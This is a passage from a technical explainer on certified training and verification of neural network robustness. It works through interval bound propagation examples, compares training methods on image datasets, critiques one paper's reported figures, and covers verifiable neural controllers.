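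A change to an input can satisfy a rule about classes but break a rule about scores, or the reverse. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 51% on an unclear image of a 7. A change that lowers this to 49% may flip the class while barely moving the scores, and one that raises it to 91% keeps the class but moves the scores a lot.

Casadio and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and ten classes of German traffic signs. Their networks had one hidden layer, with 100 ReLUs for the attack tests and 30 for the proofs. They ran Marabou on 200 test images per dataset, but only for the baseline and for networks trained with a penalty for breaking one of the rules. They used only attacks to test the networks trained by data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images) or adversarial training. All figures below are percentages, and the ordinary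 accuracies are for the 100-ReLU networks.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy, clothes / signs | Classification robustness proved, clothes / signs | Standard robustness proved, clothes / signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (baseline) | 88.2 / 92.4 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
| Data augmentation, random changes | 88.6 / 92.8 | – | – |
| Data augmentation, FGSM changes | 88.8 / 94.5 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 85.1 / 83.5 | – | – |
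| Strong classification penalty | 88.1 / 91.9 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Standard penalty | 88.2 / 93.3 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 86.6 / 93.1 | 34.0 / 4.5 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

Marabou could not prove Lipschitz robustness for any image on any network. Yet training with the Lipschitz penalty gave the best results on both weaker properties and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Standard robustness does not guarantee that the class stays the same, so one network can score 100% on standard robustness and 34% on keeping the class. If every score may move by 10, another class can overtake the top one when the lead is less than 20.

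Adversarial training made the networks much more robust to attacks, and helped more than the standard penalty. Data augmentation left the small networks less robust than the baseline, but it helped a larger 18-layer network. Marabou never checked the adversarially trained networks, so we don't know how much of their robustness was provable.

Random testing would have missed nearly all of this. When Casadio and colleagues sampled random inputs from the neighbourhoods, standard robustness held for all of them and strong classification robustness for more than 98%.

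The training program still applied the penalties only at individual inputs, which it found with PGD. The Lipschitz penalty was stricter at each input, but it gave no proved bound on the network's behavior between them.

### Interval bound propagation on one layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) supplies such a limit by applying interval arithmetic to each layer in turn. For a weighted sum, it tracks the centre and radius of each interval:

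new centre = W · (old centre) + b

new radius = |W| · (old radius)

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

Take an input with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, a distance of 0.1, and a layer with two ReLUs.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
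| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| z₂ = x₂ − x₁ + 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.1 |
| h₁ = ReLU(z₁) | – | – | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| h₂ = ReLU(z₂) | – | – | 0 to 0.1 |

The second ReLU can switch state within the neighbourhood. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) points out that IBP then discards the relation between the ReLU's input and its output. IBP therefore allows z₂ = −0.3 together with h₂ = 0.1, which is impossible because a ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input.

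Let the correct class A have the score h₁ and its rival B the score 0.5h₁ + h₂. B then lies between 0.25 and 0.65. Comparing the lowest A with the highest B gives 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, so this calculation proves nothing. It is also needlessly pessimistic, because it sets h₁ to 0.5 for one class and to 1.1 for the other. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the scores before computing the bound:

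A − B = 0.5h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15

A therefore wins throughout the neighbourhood.

### Minimising the worst-case loss

Certified training turns this bound into a loss. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is A − B. At the unchanged input the lead is 0.4 and the loss is 0.513. The proved minimum lead of 0.15 gives a worst-case loss of 0.621. Gowal and colleagues minimise a mixture of the two:

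κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss)

With κ = 1/2, the mixture is 0.567 here.

Suppose a training step lowers the bias in z₂ from 0.1 to 0. The interval for z₂ becomes −0.4 to 0, so h₂ is 0 throughout the neighbourhood. This raises the proved minimum lead to 0.25 and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.576. The ordinary loss stays the same because h₂ was already 0 at the unchanged input, so ordinary training on this input would not favour the change. Because the second ReLU now stays in one state, a verifier no longer has to split on it.

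The bounds in this example are exact because the corner x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.5 gives both the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂. In most networks the bounds are looser, but Gowal and colleagues found that a network can adapt during training until its interval bounds are tight. This works only if training starts with a distance of 0 and raises it slowly. Gowal and colleagues also start with κ = 1 so that the network first learns the ordinary task.

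IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical for large networks. Gowal and colleagues used it to train networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs on digits and CIFAR-10. They measured verified accuracy with an exact solver and counted every unresolved image as a failure. On digits, they raised the best verified accuracy for a single network from 96.3% to 97.8% at distance 0.1, and from 80.7% to 92.0% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 21.8% to 32.0% at 8/255.

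Tighter bounds often make training worse. De Palma attributes this to the interval loss being smoother and so easier to minimise. In earlier results De Palma collects, IBP alone reached 56.2% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 54.0% for a method that adds the tighter CROWN bounds. On TinyImageNet, IBP alone did worse, with 19.8% against 22.1%.

Koller and colleagues train with tighter bounds. They use zonotopes, shapes that can represent how several neurons depend on the same input, and directly penalise the size of the set of possible outputs. They aim to produce a network that a fast verifier can check without splitting.

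### Mixing attacks with bounds

Since attacks tend to underestimate the worst-case loss and IBP tends to overestimate it, recent methods train on something in between. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average:

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from interval bounds)

CC-IBP averages the scores instead of the losses. SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds for a smaller box around the point the attack found. None of these mixtures is a proved bound on the whole neighbourhood, so a branch-and-bound verifier has to provide the proof after training.

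The weight on the bounds, α, can be very small. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma used 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP. Such a small weight can still matter because the loss from interval bounds may be very large. For example, with made-up losses of 0.5 under attack and 50 from the bounds, a weight of 0.004 would add 0.2 to the total.

De Palma's own method adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The student network trains with CC-IBP and also learns to keep the outputs of its last hidden layer close to the teacher's, even when the input changes. The teacher has to be robust, because normally trained teachers gave worse results. The table shows percentages for CIFAR-10. The teachers' verified accuracy is for the first 500 test photographs only, and the figures for IBP alone come from earlier work.

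| Distance | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | IBP alone | 68.1 | – | 56.2 |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.8 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP with teacher | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | IBP alone | 48.9 | – | 35.0 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.1 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
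| 8/255 | CC-IBP with teacher | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |

At 2/255, mixing in attacks improved both ordinary and verified accuracy over IBP alone, and adding the teacher improved both a little further. But the student's accuracy on unchanged photographs was still 6.6 percentage points below its teacher's, and at 8/255 the gap was 23 points. In return, the student's robustness is known more precisely. The teacher may well be more robust at 8/255, but nobody can prove it, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.6%, while the student's lies between 35.1% and 36.4%.

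De Palma followed common practice and tuned the methods on the same images used for the final results, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues object more broadly to such comparisons because every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for verified accuracy, but papers usually report only one combination. They instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

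This search often produced better results than those published, which means the original settings were poorly tuned. It also showed that progress in recent years was smaller than it had seemed, especially at larger distances. No method was best in every case, but SABR was generally better when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when verified accuracy did.

### Veriphi's reversal on CIFAR-10

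In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report that certified training works well on digits but fails on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training does far better. They trained each network normally, adversarially or with IBP, then used β-CROWN to check 512 random test images at each distance. The tables give verified accuracy in per cent, with the training distance in brackets.

| MNIST digits | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
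|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBP (1/255) | 18 | 47 | 77 | 78 | 75 |
| Adversarial (2/255) | 30 | 43 | 63 | 65 | 60 |

| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82 | 55 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| IBP (2/255) | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial (8/255) | 94 | 90 | 80 | 67 | 58 |

Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from the number of inputs, which is 784 for a digit and 3,072 for a photograph. They argue that the interval bounds widen with the number of inputs times the distance, and with the size of the weights. But they checked the photographs at much smaller distances. At the largest distances checked, inputs times distance is about 78 for the digits and 25 for the photographs, so with similar weights the bounds should have been tighter for the photographs. Network size does not explain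 the reversal, since the digit networks had about 191,000 parameters and the photograph networks were similar in size. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the cause.

The training distances are more likely to explain part of adversarial training's lead. On the photographs, adversarial training used 8/255 (about 0.031), four times the distance used for IBP and well beyond every distance in the test. This does not explain why the IBP network did no better than the normally trained one. Other researchers' IBP networks reached 56.2% at 2/255 (about 0.008), where this one reached 0%, so the problem is probably in how Deshmukh and colleagues trained it.

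Some of the figures are also hard to believe. A proof at distance 0.1 covers every smaller distance, so a network's verified accuracy can't rise from 18% to 75% as the distance grows. Drawing different random images for each distance would shift the results by only a few points. Verified accuracy also can't exceed ordinary accuracy, yet the 94% on CIFAR-10 is well above the 78.2% ordinary accuracy of De Palma's teacher, which was also trained at 8/255. This could be because the count included images whose predicted class was wrong but stayed the same. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against certified training on photographs.

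### Controllers that are easier to verify

When a network steers a drone or robot, the rule usually covers a whole region of states. One way to prove that the system settles down is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. The controller and this function can both be neural networks that are trained together.

Li and colleagues write that training networks on counterexamples alone typically requires specially designed starting weights and may produce networks that are hard to verify. Certified training instead divides the region into boxes and computes a proved lower bound on the required condition in each one. The loss is the average of max(0, −bound), so a box adds nothing once its bound reaches 0. If training cannot raise a box's bound above 0, the program splits the box and continues with the parts.

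The small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), shows why splitting helps. For x from 0.1 to 0.9, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.7. Cutting the range at 0.5 gives bounds of 0.1 and −0.3, for an average loss of 0.15. Cutting the failing half at 0.7 gives 0.1 and −0.1. The bounds have improved without any change to the weights, and training can concentrate on the one box that still fails. (Li and colleagues use the tighter linear bounds of α,β-CROWN, which need fewer splits.)

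Counterexamples remain useful here as an additional loss, and smaller boxes make them easier to find. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that certified training produced a model five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples. This compares verification times for a single system, so it does not show how often training on counterexamples fails to produce a provable controller.
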